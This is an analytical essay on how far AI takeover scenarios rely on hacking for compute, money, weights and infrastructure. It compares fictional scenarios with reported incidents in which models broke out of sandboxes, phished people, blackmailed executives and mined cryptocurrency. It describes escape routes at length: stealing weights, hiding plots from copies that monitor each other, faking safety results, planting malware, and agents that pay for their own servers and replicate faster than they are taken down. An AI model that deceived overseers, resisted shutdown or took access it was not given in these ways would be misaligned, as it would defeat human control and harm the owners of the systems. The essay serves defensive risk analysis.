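# How much AI takeover scenarios depend on computer intrusion for resources

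## What a takeover needs and what counts as breaking in

An AI takeover is an outcome in which AI systems that pursue goals people did not intend gain lasting control over humanity's future. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who co-invented one of the training methods behind ChatGPT and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, gives a concrete test in the lectures published as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026). By his test, a takeover has happened once AI systems control what happens on Earth the way humans do now, and anyone who wanted to stop them, even a US president, would have about as much chance as a private citizen trying to stop the US military.

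A takeover scenario is a step-by-step written account of how AI could take over the world. Scenarios differ in how much hacking the AI has to do. In some, it breaks into computers to get nearly everything it needs. In others, it earns money and rents servers, or people give it control. Christiano expects AIs to have advantages in hacking, in politics and persuasion, in drones and robots, and in new weapons. Of these, only hacking necessarily involves breaking into computers. How much a takeover depends on hacking matters because better computer security could stop one that relies on break-ins, but would do much less to stop one in which the AI pays for its resources.

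### Why the AI gathers resources first

In most takeover scenarios, the AI starts as a program on someone else's machines, and the owner can switch it off. It usually becomes powerful enough to outmatch an army by acquiring resources.

Grey and Segerie (2025) argue in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that we should expect an AI to seek resources because having more resources and fewer interruptions helps with almost any goal. For example, an AI that manages a company's supply chain would do the job better if it had backup suppliers and its own computers, and if nobody shut it down in a busy week. It would have reason to seek these things even if it had no desire for power itself. Grey and Segerie cite mathematical work by Turner and colleagues, who found that the best strategy for a wide range of goals tends to keep options open.

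The experimental support they offer is thinner. In Baker and colleagues' game of hide-and-seek, software agents scored points only for hiding or for finding each other, yet the hiders learned to grab movable blocks and lock them down as barricades. So an agent can learn to seize resources without any reward for doing so, at least in a toy world. A game cannot settle whether this behaviour carries over to data centres and bank accounts.

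Philosophers tend to call what an AI would gather to take over "power". Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, follows earlier writers in using the word for whatever helps many different agents pursue many different objectives. He thinks more work is needed to establish that radical human disempowerment is likely.

In some scenarios, AI systems don't need to gather resources because humans have already done it for them. In an earlier talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano described what he then saw as the single most likely route to catastrophe. It begins with AI systems already at work almost everywhere, and the danger is that many of them fail people at once.

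### The four resources

Compute means the processors, mainly chips called GPUs, that developers use to train and run AI models. An AI needs compute to run, and with more of it, the AI can run more copies of itself at once or train a stronger successor.

Money is the easiest of the four to exchange for other things. An AI could use it to rent compute and to pay people to do things software can't. Bales uses money as his example of power for much the same reason, since it is useful whatever one wants.

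Weights are the file of learned numbers that constitutes a trained model, and whoever holds the file can run the model on suitable hardware. Researchers quoted in Cybernews' *AI builds its own successors* therefore fear leaks, which could let anyone run a powerful closed model independently. The model itself could also use a leaked copy this way. Weights are also the resource that money is least able to replace. An AI with ample money and many rented GPUs, but no copy of its own weights, can run an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone may download) but not itself.

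Control of infrastructure means the ability to operate systems that a society relies on, such as power grids and payment networks. It gives an AI leverage over the people who would otherwise shut it down. A UK government paper covered in Gizmodo's *Advanced AI Could Try to Undermine Human Control* describes a scenario in which the AI doesn't need to break in, because people hand critical roles to it. They notice too late that it is misaligned, meaning that its goals are not those its makers intended. By then it already runs critical infrastructure and may be too difficult to stop. James Mickens, a computer scientist at Harvard, worries about some of the same systems in Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue* (2026), but his scenarios involve intrusion, with a model trying to break into the power grid or tampering with financial systems to move the stock market.

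An AI seldom needs a separate route to each resource, because it can use one resource to get another. Grey and Segerie write that to spread without human help, an AI would have to make money, use it to acquire computing resources, install copies of itself on new machines and keep them running as circumstances change. The copies can then earn more money. An AI could therefore get all the resources it needs by starting with either one successful break-in or one steady job.

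### What counts as intrusion

Intrusion means gaining access to a computer system without its owner's authorization, regardless of the technical skill involved. Exploiting a software flaw and using a stolen password both count.

Using a found password to enter someone else's system counts as intrusion, even if nobody stole the password. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research* reports that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, told the US securities regulator about such a case involving an early model. During a security test, the model used a password it had discovered to gain administrator access, then collected more credentials and reached an individual's personal information. Mint's *A user’s guide to the universe of rogue AI bots* notes that people inadvertently leave login details open on the internet, and that AI agents have proved very good at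 finding them.

Fraud is different from breaking in, though the two often occur together. Grey and Segerie recount how OpenAI's GPT-4 claimed to have impaired vision so that a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, would help it with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep bots out. The lie fooled a person without breaching any system. The case is borderline because the puzzle is meant to exclude software, but getting past one on a public page falls well short of getting into somebody's account.

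Deception that wins access, such as a working login, counts as breaking in, while a con that ends in a bank transfer is only fraud. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* reports that in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, models from Anthropic and OpenAI tried to trick real people into inserting malware into an open-source software project. One Anthropic model also set up false accounts, impersonated real people and sent phishing emails, according to Mint. The false accounts alone are fraud, but the phishing was an attempted intrusion because it aimed to get people to click malicious links. Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, draws the same boundary, describing breaking in as unauthorised access by a combination of technical means or trickery.

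An AI can also do harm with access it already has. Mawson (2026), in *AI breaks through to the other side*, describes an Anthropic stress test of 16 models in which some "resorted to malicious insider behaviours", including blackmail. A screenshot shows Claude opening a new e-mail to start blackmailing a chief technology officer. Like an employee who threatens the boss from an office account, an AI that does this hasn't broken into any system.

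The plainest way for an agent to get computing resources without intrusion is to buy them lawfully, by doing paid work online and renting a server with the proceeds. ITWeb's *Self-sovereign AI agents* covers a proposal from researchers in Singapore and Berkeley for a system that earns revenue, keeps it in a digital wallet whose keys it holds, buys its own compute and replicates. The server's owner has agreed to the rental, so the agent's access is authorized. If the agent signs up under a false name, it commits fraud but not intrusion.

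### Breaking in and breaking out

News reports call most of this behaviour "going rogue". Sourbut separates it into four kinds: breaking in, breaking out, full escape and insider infiltration. He writes that the first two have already happened and the other two are still hypothetical, though perhaps not for long.

Developers often test a model in a sandbox, a closed environment that is supposed to have no path to the outside world. A model breaks out when it leaves the sandbox and breaks in when it enters a system that belongs to somebody else. OpenAI's agents did both in July 2026, when they attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. But one can easily happen without the other. In the tests that Anthropic described to the regulator, four models gained unauthorised access to outside companies' systems without having to break out, because an evaluation partner had mistakenly left the models connected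 to the internet. Their instructions indicated that they had no such connection.

The reverse case is an agent called ROME. Meyer reports in *When AI Goes Rogue* that while a lab affiliated with Alibaba was training ROME, security alerts showed that it had started mining cryptocurrency and had opened a hidden connection to an external computer. The mining misused processors the lab had given it, and the connection gave it a way out of the lab's systems. Meyer doesn't report that ROME entered a third party's system, though the alerts also included attempts to probe the lab's internal network. His account is second-hand, so it works better as an illustration than as proof.

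Breaking out can itself be an intrusion. A model that exploits a flaw in its developer's systems to get out has intruded on them, because the developer never gave permission. If it instead uses a connection that someone left open, leaving isn't an intrusion, whatever it does next. Outsiders mostly lack the detail needed to tell these cases apart in a real incident. Mickens says the explanations OpenAI and Anthropic gave for their July disclosures are plausible, but that the public doesn't know enough to verify them.

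Full escape would leave an AI running beyond its developer's control. It may involve breaking out of the developer's systems, but it doesn't have to. If the model's weights are open to download, a copy could run on a rented machine without any theft.

In insider infiltration, the AI stays where its developer put it and exploits that position. Anthropic reports in its filing that its models write a growing share of its code and do more and more of its research, including safety research. It warns that misaligned behaviour in this work could introduce vulnerabilities into its systems or into the training of future models, and acknowledges that its monitoring does not cover every deployment. An AI assigned to write code can plant a vulnerability without breaking in. If it later uses that vulnerability to enter machines it has no permission to use, that step is an intrusion.

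### The removal test

A scenario can include many break-ins and hardly depend on them. We test dependence by checking whether the scenario would still reach its next step without the break-in. If it wouldn't, the intrusion is required. If the scenario names or plainly allows another way to get the same resource, the intrusion is replaceable. If the AI gets the resource without breaking in, intrusion is absent.

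The alternative route must not involve intrusion, since an AI that could break into either of two systems still depends on breaking in. The route must also come from the scenario, because a sufficiently inventive reader could find a way around any break-in, and every break-in would then count as "replaceable". The test covers only whether the AI could still succeed, so the alternative may be slower or easier to notice.

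In an invented case, a closed AI model keeps the books for a shipping company. It also does paid translation under a made-up name and has saved $4,000. It exploits a flaw in its developer's servers to copy out its own weights, then uses a leaked password to enter a university's GPU cluster, where it starts a copy of itself. The copy sells scheduling software successfully. After some years, a port authority hires it to run the cranes and gates, and eventually nobody at the port can move a container without it.

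The theft of the weights is a required intrusion, because nothing else in the story would give the AI a file that the developer keeps private. The break-in at the university is replaceable, because without it the AI would still have $4,000 and could rent GPUs for a while. Intrusion is absent at the port, because the authority signed a contract. The made-up name is fraud and doesn't affect any of these labels.

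Small changes to the story can change the labels, though. Without the translation work, the university break-in becomes required, because the copy can't earn its rent before it has a machine to run on. If the bookkeeper is an open-weight model, the story no longer includes a theft from the developer. Each label applies to one step in one version of the story, and adding them up would mislead. Two of the three steps in the original version need no break-in, but well-guarded servers at the developer would have prevented all of it, including what happens at the port.

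## The view that takeover begins with breaking into computers

Some authors expect a misaligned AI to get its first resources by hacking. The computers it needs already exist and belong to other people, and a model that writes software well can probably also find flaws in it. These authors mostly argue through stories, which they don't present as predictions. In *How AI Takeover Might Happen in Two Years*, Joshua Clymer calls his story his worst nightmare. Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist, wrote four short scenarios about a future AI model and thinks each is too specific to be likely. The stories still suit the removal test because their writers have to decide where the AI's computers and money come from.

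### Why an AI might steal instead of paying

Stolen compute costs far less than rented compute. In *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*, Sabin (2026) reports a security researcher's point that an ordinary botnet, a network of hijacked devices under one controller, has little ongoing cost. In *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World*, Gwern imagines an AI named Clippy that rents cloud processors at $50 million an hour. At that rate, $400 million lasts eight hours. Clippy later spreads to about a billion hacked devices, whose owners pay for the electricity.

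Hacking also requires less contact with people. In the HLAI (human-level AI) takeover scenario, a model tries to run a business and finds that humans work slowly and that some want to meet in person before they trust it. Banks and cloud providers also verify their customers' identities, but an AI that breaks into a server doesn't have to open an account. Gwern's Clippy gets past identity checks with stolen credentials and a computer-generated face on video calls.

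In the HLAI scenario, the intrusion is also faster than the response to it. The model finds a way into a data centre in Montana in about an hour, while its developer later takes eight hours just to persuade US officials to shut that data centre down.

The last two reasons are limits on what money can buy. The weights of a private model aren't for sale, so an AI that wants to run copies of itself elsewhere may have to steal them. There may also be too few GPUs for sale. Clippy buys all the cloud capacity it can get, which gives it over 100 times the compute it had. The devices it hacks then multiply its compute by more than 10,000.

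### Stealing GPUs to run more copies

Steinhardt's first scenario concerns GPT2030++, a hypothetical successor to GPT-4 that is superhuman at programming, hacking and persuasion and plans about as well as a person. A user asks it to collect every fact it can find about physics and leaves it running for several weeks. Gathering information gradually becomes the model's overriding drive. To get more compute and gather information faster, it hacks into machines with GPUs and runs thousands of copies of itself. It also hacks surveillance cameras and messaging servers for more information. Eventually it predicts that people will try to shut it down, so it disrupts power grids, communication networks and defence systems before they can.

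The model uses compute from its first break-ins to carry out later ones. In a week, 2,600 copies can do about fifty years of work. The model spends much of this time finding software flaws that nobody else knows about. Steinhardt doesn't think humanity would certainly lose from there, since people are resilient, but he isn't confident that it would win.

Steinhardt offers no alternative to hacking in this scenario. The model never earns money or rents a server, so it has to break into computers to get compute, and its attacks on infrastructure also require intrusion. He doesn't explain how the model gets its weights out of its developer's systems and onto the hacked machines. If the developer keeps the weights private, the scenario also requires a theft or leak that he hasn't described.

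He does work out whether an AI could steal enough compute. He assumes that one copy running at human speed needs at most 4 × 10¹⁴ calculations per second, so 2,500 copies would need at most 10¹⁸. CoreWeave, a company that rents out GPUs, had at least 3,500 of Nvidia's H100 chips when he made the estimate. Together they could do about 3.5 × 10¹⁸ calculations per second, so the 2,500 copies could run on about 30% of one provider's chips.

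Home computers are much less useful. Most are too small to hold one copy of the model, so many of them would have to share the work and constantly exchange data over the internet. Steinhardt estimates that this would leave only a thousandth of their capacity usable. A botnet would therefore need 10²¹ calculations per second, and his largest estimate for a plausible one is just under 10²⁰. A very capable hacker might build a bigger botnet, or train smaller versions of the model to run on it, but Steinhardt considers data centres the more likely target.

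Steinhardt had smaller data centres in mind. The model's own data centre could run millions of copies, but he thought its safeguards would make a break-in hard to hide. So even in a scenario that depends on hacking, good security at the largest companies changes what the AI can steal.

Steinhardt finds another of his hacking scenarios more plausible than the physics one. In it, a government attacks a foreign target with a model trained to copy itself onto the computers it compromises, shrinking itself to fit each one. Some of the smaller copies are no longer restricted to the chosen target. They spread to a large fraction of the world's computers and phones, and people can never get their devices back. This scenario also requires intrusion, because the break-ins are themselves the catastrophe. Steinhardt ranks it alongside one in which AI systems gain power mostly through business competition.

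The model in the HLAI scenario also breaks into a data centre, but its first hacks are for money. A fictional company, Magma, trains it to maximise the profits of a real business, AI Test LLC, and gives it internet access with very little monitoring. After some weeks of ordinary business, the model hacks a small Nigerian bank and makes far more money than it had before. Training reinforces whatever raises profits, so the model then hacks several more small banks.

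To do this on a large scale, it has to send more web requests than Magma's systems allow. It finds 12 US data centres with enough powerful GPUs and gets administrator access to the one in Montana. There it deletes the running jobs and starts a copy of itself, which attacks US banks with ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until they pay). By the time the government shuts down the Montana site, there are copies in China, Iran and Europe.

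The bank hacks are replaceable as a source of money, because the model already had a legal business to run. But they also teach the model that hacking is profitable, and without that lesson it would have no reason in this story to copy itself. The Montana break-in is replaceable too, because a company with a bank account can rent GPUs, though the author doesn't mention renting.

Getting the weights away from the developer is harder to replace. Like Steinhardt, the author doesn't explain how this happens, but considers it the crucial step in almost any takeover by an AI of roughly human ability. The author concludes that securing the weights against the model itself could be extremely promising if someone found a way to do it.

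Later, the copies need fewer break-ins. The governments of China and Iran let them use a substantial share of the available compute in return for help against the United States, and AI Test LLC becomes hugely successful. The hacking puts the AI in a position where others want to make deals with it.

### When hacking is faster but not always necessary

Clippy begins as an experimental model that a technology company trains on live websites. It has read stories about an evil AI called Clippy, notices that its own situation matches them and starts to behave like that character. On one badly written website, it enters database commands into a form, a common attack called SQL injection. This gives it control of the site's server, and it copies its weights there. The company's alarms don't go off, even though the weights come to 50 terabytes.

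This break-in supplies both the weights and a machine to run them on. The machine is barely adequate, so Clippy hacks others and spreads itself across them. It then finds an arithmetic error in a new cryptocurrency that lets it create coins unnoticed, and it sells them for several hundred million dollars. This theft is closer to counterfeiting than to intrusion because it doesn't require breaking into anyone's computer. Clippy spends the money on cloud compute.

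Next, Clippy considers earning money legally by starting an outsourcing company or trading stocks, but Gwern has it reject these options because "all of that takes time". Instead it finds a flaw in Linux, which runs on many servers and small devices, and uses it to take over about a billion machines. When money runs short, it steals another half a billion dollars in cryptocurrency by sending targeted phishing emails to employees of a game company. It also hijacks drones to help disable a government supercomputer that has begun to detect it, and breaks into a privately owned supercomputer to use as its headquarters.

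Since the removal test allows for slower routes, Clippy's later theft of money is replaceable, as are its first gains in compute, which it buys. But Clippy has a reason to hurry, because it doesn't know whether its developer has noticed the escape. It would have better odds staying hidden for years or even decades if nobody has noticed, but its only copy could be gone within hours if somebody has. In the story, the researcher in charge is still asleep, and Gwern calls what Clippy does next an understandable mistake.

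The billion devices are harder to replace. Clippy uses them to train a much more capable successor after spending heavily on cloud compute, and Gwern describes no way for it to buy computing power on that scale. Clippy also has no alternative to the hacked website, without which it would still be inside a training run due to end the next day.

Gwern's plot also makes some steps easy for the hacker. Clippy filters its billion devices for adequate processors and later puts very small versions of itself on phones with little loss of ability. Steinhardt's engineers expected a model spread over consumer hardware to run slowly, perhaps taking more than a second to produce each token (a word or part of a word). If they are right, the worm could still spread, but Clippy could do much less thinking on the devices it infected.

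### Hacking the developer from inside

U3, the AI in Clymer's story, already works in a data centre, so it doesn't have to break into one. Its developer, a fictional company called OpenEye, lets it write almost all the code and run most experiments without human review. OpenEye also has copies of U3 watch one another for signs of rebellion, but U3 learns to signal to the copies that a plot is real, so they don't report it.

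U3 then hides malware in OpenEye's code, so the malware spreads whenever engineers install the code on a new machine. U3 also replaces the low-level software that starts the computers and runs their GPUs, and it estimates that people would need nearly six months to clean everything up. This is an intrusion because OpenEye had allowed U3 to write code, but not to take command of the company's machines.

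Computer intrusion gives U3 compute and lets it control what its developer learns. U3 fakes the results of safety experiments, so that useless methods for reading its thoughts look good and promising ones look worthless. Later, U3 uses billions of dollars' worth of hijacked compute for biological simulations that help it design a weapon. Clymer names no other source for compute on that scale, so the scenario requires the intrusion.

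U3 gets its weights out by another route. It stops protecting OpenEye against spies and gives a compressed copy of itself to an informant for Mossad, Israel's intelligence agency. Within months, U3 is running in Israeli, Chinese and Russian government data centres, and it reaches the open internet from a cloud server that Russian hackers set up in a hurry. This is exfiltration, since OpenEye never agreed to it, but a person with access to the company carries the file out. That route might still have worked if U3 had never planted the malware, although OpenEye's researchers would have had a better chance of catching it first.

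Once it is outside, U3 pays for much of what it needs. It takes remote jobs, trades on financial markets and runs scams, and spends the money on GPUs. After a few months it has the equivalent of 10,000 H100s in hidden clusters around the world. It also funds biotech companies with real employees, who help build the weapon while believing they are working on medicine. Clymer doesn't describe any break-in to get the money or these GPUs.

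U3 later returns to hacking. It breaks into data centres that run competing AIs and replaces those AIs with imitations, though it leaves the best-defended data centres alone. It also compromises a military communication channel and gives a US naval ship a false order to attack China, which starts a war. Clymer writes that U3 expects to win with its bioweapon even without the war, and starts it only to improve its odds. Better military security would have prevented the war, but not necessarily the takeover.

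### Amodei's botnet warning

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, made a version of this argument about the near future. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) urged AI developers to slow down so that safety work could keep up. Amodei said he had changed his mind because AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face.

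Tom's Guide's *Anthropic CEO just issued his biggest AI warning yet* quotes the passage that drew the most attention, in which Amodei argues that a similarly misaligned but more capable swarm could have done catastrophic damage. He worries that in 6 to 12 months, such a swarm could take over the whole internet with a persistent botnet, perhaps causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic chief Dario Amodei says AI industry needs to slow down* (2026) reports that he thinks even an extra year or two, if researchers used it well, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

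The warning depends on intrusion by definition, because a botnet is made of other people's computers. But it isn't a full takeover scenario, because Amodei estimates the cost of the damage but doesn't explain how a swarm would get from hijacked computers to lasting control over humanity's future. Sabin also notes that Amodei gave few specifics.

Some critics think he misread the summer's events. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told Gulf News (2026) that the agents did exactly what their training taught them, in sandboxes with extremely lax security. He said they communicated because they got rewards for it. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, calls the Hugging Face attack negligence. Sabin adds that it happened during a hacking test for which OpenAI had switched off the models' safety classifiers, the filters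 meant to catch dangerous behaviour.

These are good reasons to doubt that the agents had an agenda of their own, and they suggest that a better-run test would have contained them. But they don't show that a more capable swarm would be harmless, since an agent that hacks because of its training still gains access to other people's computers. Steinhardt's model was only collecting physics facts when it started, and Magma's was trying to make a profit for its owner.

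Other critics doubt that anyone could take over the whole internet. Numa Dhamani, who leads machine learning at the security company iVerify, says it would be expensive and nearly impossible because the internet runs on so many different networks and technologies. Greg Notch of the security company Expel finds the idea far-fetched and wants to see the steps that would lead from concept to reality.

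A swarm might not need the whole internet, though. Rahul Madduluri, co-founder of the security company Doppel, told Sabin that agents could have a global impact by compromising a few widely used software providers. In 2024, a faulty update from one security company grounded flights and disrupted hospitals around the world, according to Gulf News. That accident shows how far a disruption can spread from a single supplier, but it's weaker evidence that an attacker could stay in control of the affected machines.

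The most direct objection to the break-in view is about compute. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, points out that an AI swarm needs models and processors, which a classic botnet doesn't. He calls this dependence "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet". A provider can monitor and cut off a swarm that uses its commercial model, and an attacker who uses an open-weight model instead has to pay for compute.

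John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, similarly says that the smartest current models need massive data centres just to run, and that very little of the world's computing infrastructure could host them. He would find the fears more realistic if there were theoretical evidence that a model could replicate itself on other systems.

Steinhardt ran into this problem with home computers. It rules out the simplest scenario, in which a powerful model runs on millions of hacked phones and webcams, but not theft from data centres. Lee's claim that attackers would have to pay assumes that they can't steal the GPUs. Instead of running the model themselves, the hijacked devices could also run ordinary malware and take orders from an AI in a data centre, but then defenders could stop the AI by finding and shutting down that data centre.

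Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from new technologies, worries that developers might not be able to switch off an AI. He told Gulf News that an AI could approach a cloud provider and find a way to run on outside hardware. Its developer couldn't switch it off there, because the AI would be paying for the service itself or the paying customer wouldn't know it was present. It could then spread by hacking more machines or by getting money, for example in Bitcoin. In this account, the AI wouldn't have to hack to get compute, because it could pay for it instead. Aguirre doesn't explain how the AI would get its weights onto the outside hardware.

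## The view that an AI could buy what it needs

Anyone with a credit card can rent a server by the hour, so an AI with an income could rent its compute as a small software company does. Some authors think it would prefer renting to hacking, since a break-in gives the victim a reason to investigate.

An early version of this argument appeared on an online forum before 2015. The writer first estimated how much computing power an AI could get from hacking. Some botnets reportedly had around 350,000 machines. Folding@Home, a project in which volunteers lend their computers to science, had 290,000 and could do about 10¹⁵ calculations per second. The writer assumed that home computers would become a hundred times faster over the next 20 years and that an AI would need at least 10¹³ calculations per second. A botnet of 350,000 machines could then run about 12,000 copies of the AI.

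But the writer thought an AI would more likely sign up on oDesk, take programming jobs and rent all the computing capacity it needed instead of using a botnet. The writer considered this almost risk-free, which is an overstatement, because clients and cloud providers keep records and a client may want to know who the freelancer is, as happens in the HLAI scenario. Still, a cloud provider wants to keep a paying customer, unlike the owner of a hacked computer, who wants to remove the intruder.

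The same writer also argued that an AI that could follow all the world's communications could legitimately make a fortune on the stock market and hire people to do whatever it wanted. The trades might be legal, but the plan starts with an intrusion, because nobody would have given the AI permission to read everyone's messages.

### An agent that pays its own way

Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, set out a detailed proposal from Singapore and Berkeley for a system that earns revenue and buys its own compute. They say they don't advocate building one, and want people to think about the risks before somebody does.

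A self-sovereign agent is defined by four properties. Operational independence means it can use tools, run programs and deal with online services without a human watching. Resource autonomy means it can get and spend enough money or computing credit to keep running without a fixed human sponsor. Persistence means it can move or copy itself between computer systems, so that no single company or government could easily shut it down. Adaptive capability means it can change its methods when conditions change.

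An agent could gain these properties one at a time, so Qu and colleagues describe four levels.

| Level | What the agent can do | What can still stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool-assisted | Carry out long tasks using a sponsor's accounts and compute | The sponsor ends the program or revokes its passwords |
| 2. Economically self-sustained | Hold its own money and cover its own costs | The host shuts down the machine or account it runs on, however much money it has |
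| 3. Replication-persistent | Start new copies and pass on its keys and memory | Platforms change their rules, or its source of income dries up |
| 4. Fully self-sovereign | Rewrite its own tools and code to cope with such changes | No single organisation, at least in theory |

Three processes, which Qu and colleagues call loops, would carry an agent up these levels.

In the earning loop, the agent does paid work and spends the proceeds on its running costs. It keeps the money in a cryptocurrency wallet, because whoever holds the wallet's key controls the funds, whereas a bank would want to know the account holder's legal identity. Some companies that sell access to language models already accept cryptocurrency, as do some cloud services. The work could be freelancing, trading or writing, and one blog-writing agent reportedly earned about $200 in a week. The agent can support itself when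 it meets the break-even condition:

E[R] ≥ C_op = C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

E[R] is the revenue the agent can expect over some period, such as a week, and C_op is everything it costs to operate over the same period. That total has five parts:

- C_inf is the cost of running the model.
- C_tool is the cost of outside tools and paid services.
- C_cloud is the cost of renting servers and storage.
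- C_tx is the fees on cryptocurrency payments.
- C_retry is the money lost on failed attempts.

Qu and colleagues mention a model that, according to its developer, costs about a dollar an hour to run. At that price, an agent working around the clock needs about $168 a week before it pays for anything else. If it fails a job, it earns nothing and has still paid for the attempt.

An agent can meet this condition without being good at everything. Qu and colleagues point out that it could support itself with one narrow kind of work, or operate only when that work is profitable. Competition makes the condition harder to meet. If an agent can earn three dollars an hour while spending one on compute, a company can run a thousand similar agents and undercut it, until the price of the work falls close to the cost of the compute. A large company also buys compute in bulk and well ahead of time, while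 a lone agent pays the retail price. The agent does have the small advantage that no owner takes a share of its profit.

The replication loop starts when the agent has saved enough to pay for another copy. It rents a second server, sends over its code and settings with the ordinary tools programmers use, and starts the copy, which then earns money for itself. Each copy is now disposable. The family of copies survives as long as it meets the persistence condition:

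λ_spawn > λ_takedown

Here λ_spawn is the rate at which new working copies start, and λ_takedown is the rate at which people shut copies down. A family that gains ten copies a day and loses eight will grow.

The two conditions are harder to meet together than separately. Suppose each copy clears $5 a day after costs, and setting up a new one costs $100. A copy must then run for 20 days to pay for one successor. If cloud providers close its accounts after 10 days on average, the copies die out, even though each one is profitable while it runs. Providers could therefore defeat agents like this without catching every copy quickly.

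Average rates can also mislead, because copies that all use the same cloud company could disappear in an afternoon. Qu and colleagues respond that an agent would spread its copies across several providers and countries.

In the adaptation loop, the agent tracks its profits, its failures and how often platforms ban it. It proposes a change to its own methods, tests it, adopts it and reverses it if results get worse. A level 4 agent would respond this way when a platform closes the accounts it depends on.

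None of these steps requires a break-in. The agent doesn't even have to steal weights, because it can pay an online service to run a model for it and copy only its own code, keys and memory. The company that runs the model can then cut the agent off, which is the objection Rob T. Lee raised about swarms. An agent that runs an open-weight model on rented GPUs avoids this problem but pays more for servers.

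The proposal avoids the weights problem partly by starting with a human developer who launches the agent on purpose and chooses its goal, such as making money or surviving for as long as possible. Qu and colleagues expect early developers to keep a share of the income, perhaps through a wallet shared by all the copies, which would let the developer stop the copies by withdrawing the funds. A closed model that turned against its developer would start without a wallet or a copy of itself outside the developer's systems.

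An agent that starts out working honestly might turn to crime. Qu and colleagues warn that one built to maximise income could find that spam or phishing pays better than legal work. It could also hire people to help with crimes, through sites where agents already pay humans for physical tasks. Phishing for passwords would be an intrusion the agent could do without, as long as its lawful work still covered its bills.

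Qu and colleagues concede that nobody has yet shown an agent supporting itself over a long period in realistic conditions. In a 2025 test of freelance work that they cite, even a leading agent completed only 2.5% of projects. They also know of no thorough test that measures an agent's revenue and costs together, so an agent that does well on existing tests could still be losing money. Small early mistakes build up over a long job. When agents modify themselves, they often break something that used to work. The nearest existing cases are chatbots such as Truth Terminal, which has a social media account and a cryptocurrency wallet, but most such chatbots depend on issuing novelty coins.

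Qu and colleagues reply to sceptics that such obstacles delay self-sovereign agents without ruling them out. Control by cloud companies and governments, they write, "affects prevalence, not existence". That may well be true, but a takeover depends on prevalence. A few hidden agents that pay for their own servers could do real harm without coming anywhere near control of humanity's future, and Qu and colleagues don't describe how agents would get from one to the other. They do argue that rare systems can matter, citing early malware, botnets and blockchains. But malware and botnets grew by using computers without their owners' consent, so they are poor evidence for how far an agent could spread by paying.

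### Sable steals first and takes jobs later

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares combine theft, purchase and paid work in one story in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which explains why they expect superhuman AI to kill everyone. According to SuperSummary's study guide to the book, a fictional company named Galvanic runs its new model, Sable, on 200,000 GPUs overnight to solve mathematical problems. Sable has no direct internet access, but it knows that Galvanic will train it further on whatever reasoning succeeds that night. While it solves the problems, it therefore keeps repeating the thoughts it wants later copies to have. Galvanic then releases Sable to large corporations, which install it themselves, so Sable has not yet broken into anything when its copies begin to work together inside the customers' networks.

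Sable's first aim is independence, for which it needs its weights, an eight-terabyte file. Yudkowsky and Soares don't specify how it gets them. It might exploit a corporate spy, hack through a software flaw, or hide the data in legitimate file transfers. All three are exfiltration, but only the hack is clearly an intrusion, so the intrusion counts as replaceable under the removal test.

Sable also needs somewhere to run unobserved. It gets 2,000 GPUs, a hundredth of what it used on the first night, through some combination of cryptocurrency theft, bank fraud, blackmail and computing capacity diverted from existing server farms. Diverting capacity would normally mean breaking in. But Sable could instead buy GPUs with money from fraud or blackmail, which can be done without breaking in, so this intrusion is replaceable too.

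It is less clear that Sable could have paid for the GPUs honestly at this stage. At a dollar per GPU per hour, 2,000 of them cost $48,000 a day, or about $17.5 million a year. A hundred freelancers earning $20 an hour would have to work around the clock to cover that. An AI that can run many copies at once might manage it, but it would first need a hundred clients to hire it.

Sable does earn wages later, but this comes after a break-in for which the story offers no clear substitute. Galvanic plans to release Sable-mini, a smaller model trained to imitate the full one. *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a set of notes from AI in Context, a video channel that retold the story, quotes the passage in which copies of Sable break into Galvanic and replace the finished weights with their own version. Galvanic then releases that version to the public.

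Sable had already influenced its own training once without breaking in, by repeating thoughts during the overnight run, which strengthened certain habits. Now it wants to choose the new model's weights exactly, so the plan as written requires the intrusion, though a more patient Sable might have accepted less exact control.

Over the next two months, copies of Sable-mini take remote jobs, passing interviews with computer-generated video. They also run scams and befriend lonely people. To get access to biology laboratories, Sable bribes researchers, funds laboratories abroad and campaigns for more AI software in research. Most of this takes money or persuasion, but Sable-mini carries out much of it, and Sable-mini reached the public in this form because Sable broke into Galvanic. So the wages don't show that Sable could have reached the same position by earning alone.

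Later Sable releases an engineered virus that causes cancer. People respond by devoting every GPU in the world to Sable-mini, which can design cures for individual patients. Sable gains far more compute this way than it had stolen.

Yudkowsky and Soares say the details of their story are illustrations and only the ending is a prediction. They compare this to playing chess against Stockfish, a program much stronger than any human, where you can predict that you'll lose but not which moves it will make. This explains why they list several ways to get the weights and the GPUs. Showing that one wouldn't work doesn't answer them, because they expect a superhuman AI to find another. But listing possible methods doesn't show that any would succeed, and the story assumes from the start that Sable is capable enough to make one of them work.

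### Renting servers with ransom money

In a variant of *AI 2027*, a widely read takeover scenario from 2025, copies of a model called Agent-2 get loose and acquire servers and GPUs by semi-legitimate means. For example, they might use money from ransomware to rent servers instead of breaking into them.

In this scenario, the AI rents servers through an ordinary purchase, even if it lies about who it is. But the rent money comes from ransomware, which has to run on a victim's computer without the owner's permission. The AI therefore still relies on intrusion, for money instead of compute. It would not need to if it could cover the rent by working.

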